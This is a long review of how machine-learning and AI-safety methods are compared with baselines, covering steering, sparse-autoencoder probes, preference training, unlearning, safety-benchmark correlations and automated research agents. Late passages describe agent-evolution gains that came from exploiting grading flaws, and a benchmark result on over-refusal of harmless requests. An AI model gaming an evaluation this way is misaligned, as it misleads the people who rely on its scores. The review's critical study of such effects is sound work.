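Li also used default settings, which may not have suited some methods. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, measured how much settings matter compared with seeds. They studied ten algorithms that learn from fixed recordings of behavior in robot simulations and video games. For most of the algorithms, they tried about 200 hyperparameter settings on each dataset.

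In 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds. Without outliers, the share was 83%. It depends partly on how wide a range of settings the search covers, because a wide range includes some that perform very badly. Comparing two methods at one arbitrary setting each therefore usually risks a larger error than seed noise.

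Among the best quarter of settings, however, the choice of setting mattered about as much as the choice of seed. A comparison of two well-tuned methods can therefore easily pick the wrong winner if the runs aren't repeated. Omi and colleagues also found that 25 to 50 trials achieved most of the possible improvement in continuous-control tasks (mostly simulated robots), but the ranking of the algorithms took more trials to stabilize.

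The choice of tasks can also change which algorithm wins. In random subsets of ten of the 57 continuous-control datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first about 25% of the time. With 20 datasets, this fell to about 15%.

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) found that the settings that look best can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning. On a pendulum task, the same random search found good settings in some repeats and failed in others. If researchers report scores from the tuning seeds, they count the luck that made a setting look good as part of its performance. Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend tuning on one set of seeds and testing on another. In a fair comparison, researchers give both methods the same tuning budget, then freeze their settings and rerun both with fresh seeds.

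### When a comparison finds no gain

As Colas and colleagues stress, noise may hide a real gain even after fair tuning and several reruns, so failing to detect a gain doesn't prove there is none. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) tested an addition to GRPO with five seeds and found no measurable improvement. The 95% confidence interval for its effect ran from a loss of 9.4 points to a gain of 6.8, which is compatible with a large improvement, no effect or serious harm to performance.

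Confirming a null takes even more runs than detecting a gain of the same size. Suppose an intervention has no effect at all, and anything within one point of zero counts as a null. To pass the pair of equivalence tests that Lakens recommends 80% of the time, each method needs about

n ≈ 2σ² × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 1²

runs, where 1.645 is the threshold for each one-sided 5% test, and 1.28 leaves a 10% chance of failing each of them. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that is about 430 runs per method. With a standard deviation of half a point, as in the VEPO experiments, it is only about five.

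## Safety and interpretability methods compared with simple baselines

Most re-evaluations have tested methods for making models more accurate or faster to train. Researchers have retested far fewer of the methods a safety sweep would try, which aim to make models safer or easier to control. The most useful comparisons cover methods that read or change a model's internal state, train it on preferences, or remove something it has learned.

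### Steering a model from the inside

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Some concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers who know the direction for "the Golden Gate Bridge" can detect the concept by measuring how far the activations point that way. They can also steer the model toward the concept by pushing its activations in that direction as it writes. In principle, steering could also control behavior that matters for safety.

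Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared many ways of finding such directions. Four of them matter most here:

- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands. It learns the features from unlabeled text, and a language model then guesses what each one represents.
- Difference-in-means takes the average activations for texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average for texts that don't. The result is the concept's direction.
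- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled activations. The direction it learns is the one that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it.
- ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, also learns one direction from labeled examples. Its training rewards the direction both for detecting the concept and for making the model write about it.

The simplest alternative is prompting. For steering, researchers have a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then they put it before the user's request.

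Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took the concepts from the labels of published SAE features, which should have favored SAEs. Methods that learn from labeled examples got 144 examples per concept. They tuned each method separately. For each concept, they chose the steering strength using half of the test instructions, then scored the method at that strength on the other half.

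A language model gave every steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that gets a zero on any rating scores zero overall. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

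| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains small edits to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of extra weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
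| LAT (main direction among differences between pairs of texts) | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA (direction in which activations vary most) | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector (learned from example responses) | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

None of the eight methods that steer along a direction beat prompting, on average or at any single layer. The gap was also wider on the larger, 9-billion-parameter model, where prompting scored about 50% higher than it did on the smaller model and ReFT-r1 scored slightly lower.

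The interpretability methods did better at detection, where three of the ten (difference-in-means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1) scored higher than prompting, but only by about 0.01. Four of the ten beat a classifier that just counts words. Two gradient-based methods, which aren't in the table, did worse than guessing.

The two SAE rows differ in how the feature was picked. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labeled examples instead of the automatic feature labels, so much of the poor detection score reflects bad labels rather than a lack of useful features. They acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. Picking features with labeled examples did not improve steering.

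The detection test may also have favored methods that learn from labeled examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained each concept, while the Gemma model wrote the ordinary texts without it. A trained classifier could have partly learned to tell the two models' writing apart, which might also explain why counting words worked so well. GPT-4o-mini also wrote some harder texts without the concept, so this shortcut wouldn't always have worked.

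#### The defense of sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They labeled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. If a feature was active mainly on posts tagged "baseball", they labeled it "baseball". They then steered Gemma 2 9B with the 50 best matches between features and tags.

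With tags from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their procedure on one layer and got similar results on another layer that they had not used for tuning. When they steered with randomly chosen features and the old labels, the scores were close to the low ones in AxBench. The improvement therefore probably comes from their choice of features and labels, not from some other difference in their setup.

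This is good evidence that some SAE features can steer a model well. But AxBench started with a list of concepts and measured how well each method could produce them, while Jørgensen and Hansen started with about 131,000 features and kept the ones that matched a tag best. A developer who wants to control a particular behavior needs a feature for that behavior, and the SAE may not contain one.

Jørgensen and Hansen also say that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters if the aim is to understand models, and they suggest that SAEs are still useful for research. For someone who only wants to control a model, prompting is the right baseline because it requires few resources and already works.

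### Sparse autoencoders as probes

SAEs might still help detect things inside a model, such as signs of deception. A probe that uses a few meaningful features could need less data than one that uses raw activations. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones on one dataset.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Their baselines were five standard kinds of classifier, each tried with ten hyperparameter settings. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options to measure how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available.

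With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help on average with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did worse when some training labels were wrong, and often worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English texts, but 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French.

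They also found how a weak baseline could have produced the earlier positive result. Their main tests used only the activations at a text's last token, and SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When they let the SAE probes use every token but kept the baselines on the last one, the SAE probes won on 19.6%. This fell to 8.7% once they gave the baselines a good way to use every token too, so more than half of the apparent wins came from giving the SAE probes more information.

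Kantamneni and colleagues mention one contrary result. Gallifant and colleagues found in 2025 that a modified SAE probe beat the baselines on safety-related datasets, but those baselines used only one token. In the 113-task study itself, one SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and it was much better than logistic regression at classifying sentences that the original dataset had mislabeled. But logistic regression could also reveal that many of the labels were wrong.

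SAE probes gave no consistent advantage over tuned baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues tried eight SAE designs from about fourteen months of research, and the newer ones did slightly but not significantly better.

### Training on preferences

Li compared 19 alternatives with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, but used default settings throughout. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned DPO and seven of its successors separately on each task. They usually tried at least six values of β, which sets how strongly the preferences affect training, with up to four learning rates.

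The table shows how many of the seven successors scored higher than DPO. For instruction following, a language model judged the answers against a reference model's, with a correction for length.

| Task and model size | DPO | Best successor | Successors ahead of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 3 billion parameters | 91.2% | 92.6% | 5 of 7 |
| Instruction following, 3 billion | 11.4% | 11.2% | 0 of 7 |
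| Instruction following, 8 billion | 26.8% | 28.3% | 3 of 7 |
| Math, 7 billion | 30.2% | 30.0% | 0 of 7 |
| Math, 14 billion | 32.8% | 32.8% | 0 of 7 |

The leads over DPO are all small. On summaries, the largest is 1.4 points, about what chance would produce with 500 test examples. At 8 billion parameters, IPO, SimPO and ORPO beat DPO by 0.8 to 1.4 points, but each score has a standard error of about 0.8, so none of these leads is convincing.

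The other four successors were clearly worse than DPO at that size, by 3.6 to 6.0 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues trace this to the form of the loss. DPO uses

loss = −log σ(β(r_w − r_l))

where r_w and r_l are the model's scores for the better and worse answers, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two scores matters. ASFT, the weakest successor, instead uses

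loss = −log σ(β·r_w) − log σ(−β·r_l)

which pushes each score up or down separately, even if the better answer is already far ahead. At 8 billion parameters, all four methods that depend only on the gap beat all four that don't. If the two groups were really equivalent, the chance of such a clean split in that direction would be 1 in 70. The four weaker methods are thus harmful changes relative to DPO at this size, not nulls.

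The tuning wasn't perfectly equal. At 8 billion parameters, DPO was tried with 18 combinations of settings, NCA with 36 and SimPO with only 7, though SimPO's inventors had recommended some of its settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues also seem to have chosen the instruction-following settings by the same scores they report, which makes every method look a little better than it is. Neither problem explains why NCA lost despite having the most combinations.

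The researchers also had to change two of the methods. As published, ORPO and ASFT combine preference training with ordinary fine-tuning in a single stage. In that form, ORPO scored 14.8% on instruction following, but with a separate fine-tuning stage first it reached 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4% in the same experiment. Someone who tested only the published version would have concluded that ORPO was far worse than DPO.

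A smaller study, *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024), similarly found that DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO scored almost the same at their best settings. But DPO's score fell sharply at worse settings, so the other two may be better choices for someone who can't do much tuning.

Before preference training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 10.3% on instruction following, and all eight methods raised this by more than 10 points. A sweep that compared them with the model without preference training, as Chen and colleagues do, would therefore count all eight as successes. If the baseline were tuned DPO instead, the sweep might not find an improvement from any of DPO's seven successors.

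None of these tests measures safety, and differences between methods may not carry over from one test to another. Li compared five training methods whose scores differed by 19.3 points on the school math the models were trained for. The scores differed by only 0.5 points on a harder math test and by an equally small amount on general reasoning tests.

### Making models forget

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge, such as private information, from a trained model without damaging its other knowledge. The simplest competent baseline is probably gradient difference (GradDiff or GADiff), which trains the model to do worse on the material it should forget while still doing well on the material it should remember.

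*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares unlearning methods on two models that read both images and text. Most earlier benchmarks used one configuration for every method. Many of the configurations in the new study made the models forget everything equally, including what they should have remembered. After a separate configuration search for each method, the strongest methods made the models forget much more selectively. No newer method beat GADiff, which had the best overall balance.

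The scoring may have helped GADiff, though. The ranking subtracts the score on forgotten material from the score on retained material, so it seems to reward forgetting as much as possible. Too much forgetting can be a flaw, since an unusually bad score on one topic can reveal that someone removed it. GradDiff also came first in *OpenUnlearning* (2025), an earlier comparison on text models, when the ranking left out privacy. The paper attributes this to GradDiff's tendency to forget too much.

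A fair comparison sometimes requires extra tuning of the old method. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) describes a competition whose entrants had repeatedly adjusted their methods to raise the official score. The organizers therefore also tuned the existing methods directly on that score. With less tuning, they might have wrongly concluded that the new entries were better.

Many published defenses against adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model misbehave, also failed when evaluators retested them with attacks adapted to the defenses.

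### When safety scores follow general ability

A method can also beat a good baseline on a safety benchmark without improving anything specific to safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety scores follow general ability. The paper gave 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including tests of math, knowledge and common sense. This score is the first principal component, the weighted combination of the twelve results that varies most between models. It was compared with the models' scores on each safety benchmark using rank correlation, with the safety scores arranged so that higher means safer.

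| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising models on hard questions | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −0.37 |
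| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first four safety benchmarks correlate with general ability at least as strongly as a typical capability test does. A developer could raise scores on those four just by training a larger model. On the sycophancy test, more capable models did worse.

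The formula used for a score can matter as much as the property it measures. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, has a correlation of only 0.20.

These correlations are across different models, whereas a sweep usually changes one model in many ways, so the correlations don't show that any particular intervention works by raising capability. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score may still isolate calibration in comparisons of techniques on a single model. Measuring general ability before and after each intervention in a sweep can show directly whether capability rose. If a method raises scores on both TruthfulQA and ordinary question answering by three points, it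 may simply have made the model more accurate, which is a real improvement but probably not one specific to safety.

Later studies found that safety benchmarks also disagree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability ranked models in similar orders, but those for the same safety concept often didn't. According to the paper, this doesn't make the safety benchmarks bad, because a concept such as safety may have several parts.

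*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks, given to 134 models, measured about three separate things. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that merely look harmful, with correlations of −0.67 and −0.77. An intervention that makes a model refuse more requests of both kinds could therefore look like an improvement on the first two tests and a harm on the third.

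*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler baseline for R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The baseline always answers "unsafe". R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, the baseline scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 52.7%, so the baseline scores 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 real models. The model that was best at recognizing safe records scored only 0.70.

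R-Judge's correlation with capability also depended on the scoring. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard knowledge test, but the share of safe records a model recognized had a correlation of only 0.16. Correlations from a handful of models are about as unreliable as gains from a handful of seeds. The 0.16 correlation had been 0.85 with the first nine models. Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and another safety benchmark in seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared when they tested 18.

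### Which methods researchers choose to retest

Very few controlled comparisons like these exist. The evidence here comes from a handful of studies, plus 30 human ideas that one team tested alongside its automated researchers. None of these studies compares training methods for reducing deception or sabotage, which a safety sweep would probably include.

The methods in these studies, like those in the earlier re-evaluations, had already worked in someone's experiments, so the share that beat simple baselines is probably higher than it would be for the ideas in a sweep. Selection also biases this share in the other direction, because researchers may choose popular methods that they already doubt, and a famous method that loses to prompting makes a more interesting paper than one that wins as expected. The first bias is probably larger, since most ideas in a sweep have passed no earlier test.

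## What automated searches for better models and agents have recorded

Records of automated searches include failures, so they come closer than re-evaluations of published methods to showing how often a newly proposed change helps. However, the records show only whether the search kept each change, and a search can easily keep changes that do nothing.

The best-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model. It tries to lower the validation loss, which is the loss on text that the model didn't train on. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of notes on the project, describes the loop:

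1. The agent reads the current code and edits it to test an idea, such as a higher learning rate.
2. It trains the model for five minutes and reads the score.
3. If the run crashes, it tries to fix the problem a few times, then gives up on the idea.
4. If the score improves, it keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it restores the previous version.
5. It starts again without asking a human.

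Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reports that one search kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments and a larger one kept 29 out of 276. The list of 15 includes the unchanged baseline, so the true number may be 14. Fortune (2026) reports that a two-day search ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. The 276-experiment search may have been an early stage of the two-day one, in which case some of its 29 changes didn't make the final list of 20.

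Tan writes that every kept change helped and that the agent "correctly discarded" the rest. The agent judged each change by a single run, which can't establish either claim.

### How many changes the loop would keep by luck

Suppose all 700 changes were exact nulls, so their scores differed only by chance, and the agent kept a change only if it beat the best single score so far. The first change has to beat the baseline, which it does half the time. The second has to be the best of three scores, a chance of one in three, and so on. The expected number of kept changes is

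1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ ln(701) − 0.42 ≈ 6.1

where ln is the natural logarithm. Luck alone would therefore produce about six "improvements". The number grows very slowly, since doubling the number of tries adds only about 0.7.

| Search | Experiments | Changes kept | Expected if all were nulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small version | 83 | 14 or 15 | 4 |
| Larger version | 276 | 29 | 5 |
| Two-day search | about 700 | about 20 | 6 |

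All three searches kept at least five standard deviations more changes than this, so some of the changes must have been real improvements. But a large real gain also makes it easier for later changes with no real effect to be kept, because the score to beat becomes an ordinary score for the improved model instead of a lucky one. Subtracting the 6 changes expected from luck from the 20 kept therefore doesn't give the number of real improvements. If two large gains split the 700 tries into three equal stretches, luck would add about five kept changes in each, for an expected total of 17 including the two gains. With three large gains, the expected total would be 22. The 20 useful changes could therefore include only two or three large improvements, with the rest kept by luck.

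This calculation doesn't account for harmful changes, which rarely set a record. Removing them has a limited effect because the expected number of kept changes grows only logarithmically with the number of nulls. If only 100 of the 700 changes were nulls and the rest were harmful, luck would still produce about four kept changes.

At least one of the 15 kept changes was probably luck. The agent had kept a 5% warmup, a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training, but the gain didn't reproduce in a later overnight session. The agent had also tried a particular random seed as if it were a setting, and that gain didn't reproduce either.

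### What a successful transfer shows

The evidence that the changes worked as a set is much better. The agent found them on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer one. Autoresearch grew out of the nanochat project, whose *Leaderboard* lists record times for training a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of 22 tests. The changes reduced the time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

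Karpathy had trained the previous record model seven times. Its scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268 and averaged 0.2571, barely above GPT-2's 0.2565. With the agent's changes, five runs averaged 0.2690 after training on 8% less text. If the new runs vary as much as the old ones, the increase over the old average is nearly four standard errors. The search seems to have selected changes by validation loss, not by these 22 tests, so the gain isn't just from choosing changes that happened to score well on them.

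The transfer doesn't show that each of the 20 changes helped. Four changes that each saved 3% would together save slightly more than 11%, even if the other 16 did nothing. Some of the 16 could be slightly harmful. To find out which changes matter, researchers can remove each one in turn and retrain the model, ideally with several seeds.

In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect had two coding agents make about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The agents tried to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible, and could change only the optimizer and related settings. Their best recipe took 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human one. Some of the components one agent had kept were making training slower, and about 20 of the 60 steps saved came from a round of pruning in which it removed components one at a time and re-tuned some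 settings.

The agents also rejected ideas that may have been good. When they tested a new optimizer, they didn't always re-tune the learning rate first, and they sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had fallen to its final value. For example, Prime Intellect says the agents abandoned Soap too early. Soap is one of the matrix-based optimizers that beat AdamW in the tuned comparisons, and it later became part of both agents' best recipes.

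In another session, the agents had to propose new ideas rather than combine public ones. None improved on the baseline. This suggests that the base rate of real improvements depends heavily on where ideas come from, though the agents' poor tuning may have hidden some gains.

Agents can learn to allow for noise. In a later experiment with about 100 agent runs, Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too large. In 62 of the runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that the loss changes slightly even when the seed stays the same, because GPUs don't always run calculations in the same order.

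### The best of many noisy scores

Picking the best of many candidates inflates the winner's score, just as picking the best of many tuning trials does. If the candidates are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of σ, the best of 10 will score about 1.5σ above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5σ and the best of 1,000 about 3.2σ.

If the candidates really do differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. When true quality also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of s, the genuine part is on average

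s² / (s² + σ²)

of the lead. Suppose s is 1 point and σ is 4 points. The best of 100 candidates will appear to lead by about 10 points, of which only 0.6 will be real. If the search averages 16 runs of each candidate, σ falls to 1 point. The winner then appears to lead by only 3.5 points, but about 1.8 of them are real. Better measurement makes the reported gain smaller and the actual gain larger.

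Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied this problem in agent evolution. Agent evolution leaves the language model unchanged and searches for improvements to what surrounds it, such as its prompt, its written instructions (called skills), its stored memories or the software that runs it. They tested seven evolution methods with six models on four benchmarks, in 1,030 independent searches.

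Zeng and colleagues examined SkillOpt-Lite, which edits a skill document, and GEPA, which rewrites a prompt. They tested both on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent solves computing tasks by typing commands. During the searches, each candidate made one attempt at each of 18 validation tasks, and scores appeared to rise by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When they re-evaluated every version with eight attempts per task, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

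Luck alone would produce an apparent gain about as large. If the validation tasks are as noisy as the test tasks, a score based on one attempt at each of the 18 validation tasks has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Each search produced only about four versions, and the best of four equally good versions scores about one standard deviation, or 7 points, above the average.

Selecting candidates by noisy scores can also block later progress. In some searches, an ordinary candidate got a very high score by luck, and later candidates couldn't beat that score even if they were better, so the search stalled within four rounds. When Zeng and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per task, the mean final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best result from 16 searches rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. The searches had evidently been proposing real improvements and failing to keep them, but identifying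 them took 16 times as much evaluation.

### Telling good candidates from bad ones

Zeng and colleagues checked directly whether good candidates existed. They had a model write 100 skills based on ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then tried each skill 16 times on ten other tasks. The pass rate with a randomly chosen skill was 49.2%. If someone could pick the best skill for each task, the estimated rate would be 61.8%.

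Most of that 12.6-point difference comes from picking the best of many uncertain estimates. When the team simulated 100 equally good skills and analyzed them the same way, the rate still reached 58.4%. That leaves about 3.4 points as evidence of real differences. This figure depends on a setting in the statistical model and ranges from 2.2 points, which isn't distinguishable from zero, to 6.4.

They also point to one skill that passed 57.5% of the time across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. This is weaker evidence, because a skill's pass rate over 160 attempts has a standard error of up to 4 points. If 100 skills were equally good, the best could still score as much as 10 points above the average by chance.

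A second experiment tested whether a search could find the better skills, using another 100 skills and 11 tasks. Each selection rule could use only one or two attempts per skill on a task. The higher-scoring skill was truly the better one 49.7% of the time. Language models that read the full record of an attempt were no more accurate, at 45–49%.

A result near 50% was almost inevitable. Each attempt either passes or fails. If two skills pass with probabilities p and q, and the search flips a coin when they tie, it picks the better one with probability

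1/2 + (p − q)/2

Even a skill that passes 10 percentage points more often will win only 55% of the time. A real search adds up scores over all its validation tasks, so it has more information. With 18 tasks and a true difference of 3 points, it should pick the better skill about 62% of the time. This is still poor, and the searches that Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated made no real progress at that level of noise.

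#### What false acceptance says about harm

They also estimated how many of the skills each rule accepted were really worse than the baseline, which had no evolved skill. The 95% intervals are capped at 100%.

| Selection rule | Accepted skills worse than the baseline | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.5% | 17–45% |
| GEPA's rule | 31.6% | 17–46% |
| AI judge, using the ACE method's instructions | 39.0% | 23–55% |
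| AI judge, scoring one skill at a time | 39.9% | 22–57% |
| AI judge, comparing pairs | 57.6% | 34–81% |
| SkillOpt-Lite's rule | 59.4% | 13–100% |
| Higher score on one attempt | 62.1% | 19–100% |

Choosing by score looks twice as bad as choosing at random, but the interval is wide enough that it could be better. None of the rules clearly differs from random choice.

The figure for random choice is the most useful one for estimating a base rate. Random choice ignores the scores, so 30.5% is an estimate of the share of skills in the pool that are worse than the baseline. If no skill had any effect, the estimate should be around 50%, so this pool probably contained more helpful skills than harmful ones.

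The estimate counts a skill as worse even if it lowers the success rate by only a tenth of a point, so skills with almost no effect fall into both the 30% counted as worse and the 70% counted as better. Those figures therefore don't show how many skills did meaningful harm or were genuine improvements. The baseline also had only about ten attempts per task, and an unlucky baseline would make the whole pool of skills look better than it was. The model had written the skills partly from records of six of the 11 tasks, which may have made them more helpful on those tasks than on others.

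#### Searches with less noise

False successes were less common in the live searches of Sun and colleagues, who measured candidates much more precisely. A small language model proposed changes to a program that predicts forest cover type, making up to eight proposals in each of 200 rounds. The search tested every proposal on the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and the researchers then used 50,000 other examples to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement. They ran every selection rule 30 times.

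| Selection rule (2,000 examples) | Accepted changes, all runs | False | Final real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive gain | about 390 | 75 (19%) | 7.04 points |
| Elite (keeps a group of good versions) | about 430 | 89 (21%) | 6.72 points |
| Significance test at 5% for each candidate | about 190 | 4 (2%) | 6.45 points |
| Bonferroni correction for all 1,600 possible tests | about 40 | 0 | 2.35 points |
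| REUSE | about 95 | 0 | 7.02 points |

In the *PACE* experiments, by comparison, at least 72% of the changes that a greedy rule accepted were false. The difference probably comes from the large test sets and a starting program that was easy to improve. Using five times as many test examples barely helped the first rule, which still accepted 71 false changes. That rule accepts any positive gain, and most new candidates probably have almost no effect once a search has found the large gains.

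An agent that repeatedly sees its scores on the same test can adapt its later proposals to that test's peculiarities. REUSE, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, also guards against this problem. It shows the agent only whether a change was accepted, and it corrects for every sequence of decisions that the agent could have seen. With eight candidates per round, two acceptances in nine rounds can happen in 2,304 ways, so later changes need very strong evidence. Early changes need much less, which probably helps explain why REUSE gained more than the Bonferroni rule.

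The rule that accepted 75 false changes ended with almost the same real gain as REUSE. In this experiment, the false changes mostly wasted effort and cluttered the program. The experiment covers only one simple classification task, though.

### Gains that come from the evaluation

Some published gains from agent evolution are 10 to 40 points, far too large to be due to luck. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on 12 benchmarks with three models and found that many came from flaws in the grading. On a spreadsheet benchmark, the grading software treated every formula as an empty cell. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 33.5% before evolution and 64.6% after. Adding only a sentence that told the model to write numbers instead of formulas brought its score to 62.5%. On a mathematics benchmark, one answer option was correct in all 85 questions where it appeared.

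Wherever the researchers found such a flaw, they repaired the grading and scored the same prompts and skills again. Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points. Under the one-point threshold from the earlier examples, 10 of the 22 results still count as improvements, 10 as nulls and 2 as harmful.

The six largest remaining gains, between 5.5 and 7.6 points, come from two benchmarks. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several articles, the evolved prompts helped retrieve more of the relevant articles. The gains on the other benchmark, which tests spreadsheet tasks, are more doubtful because they seem to come from avoiding formulas that the repaired software still couldn't calculate.

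The median of 0.8 also leaves out four benchmarks where the team found no flaw to repair, and where gains ranged from 2.7 to 18.3 points. On one of them, which tests whether a model protects private information, adding one sentence achieved almost the whole gain. The improvement was therefore simple, but it could still be real. With the repaired grading, evolving new prompts and skills produced mostly small gains, except on HotpotQA and a few other benchmarks. Two methods that rewrite an agent's code improved results on a household-task benchmark by 16 to 32 points, mainly because the original agent's memory held only its last two steps.

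An intervention that exploits a grading flaw is hard to classify as an improvement, a null result or a harm. It raises the measured score, and will do so again with every new seed, so only a different evaluation can show that the underlying ability hasn't changed.

#### Running the evaluation on an unchanged model

Researchers can find other measurement errors by running an unchanged model through the same evaluation. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains* while testing self-training, in which a language model learns from its own answers. They checked whether Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had learned to solve new competition problems. An established measure counts a problem as new if the original model never solved it in 128 attempts and the trained model solves it at least once.

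In a second evaluation, the untrained model solved 7 of the 25 problems (28%) it had never solved in the first, so it appeared to have learned them. Chance can explain this, because a model that solves a problem once in 400 attempts on average has a 73% chance of missing it in any 128 attempts and a 27% chance of solving it at least once in the next 128.

A single test of an unchanged model can give a misleading estimate of the error rate. In one such test, requiring two correct answers removed all seven false discoveries, so the stricter measure's error rate seemed to be zero. But Xu and colleagues had 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, and across the 110 possible comparisons between them, the stricter measure gave a false discovery rate of 5.8% for the problems that looked unsolved. These comparisons overlap, so they provide much less evidence than 110 independent ones.

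A statistical test that compares each problem's result with all 11 evaluations together replaced the measure. With this test, three kinds of self-training improved 0 to 2 of the 22 problems that the original model had rarely or never solved, while training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11. The method can therefore detect real gains. After both kinds of training, 88 to 106 of 1,163 medium-difficulty problems also went from solved to unsolved, compared with about 8 for the unchanged model.

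These results come from one model with small updates to its weights, which is their main limit. On the ten problems that the original model had not solved in any evaluation, self-training and learning from a stronger model also did not differ significantly.

### How often researchers run the necessary checks

Comparing search methods is even harder than comparing their candidates, because two searches with the same method can end with different results. In over 60% of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons, the average difference between methods was smaller than the typical random difference between single runs. They also surveyed 171 results from nine papers on agent evolution, in which the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. No result came with an error estimate, and only six were averages over more than one search.

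Detecting a 3.4-point difference takes about five searches per method on the spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench, according to the standard sample-size formula. Researchers who ran each of four methods once on Terminal-Bench would identify the best one only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

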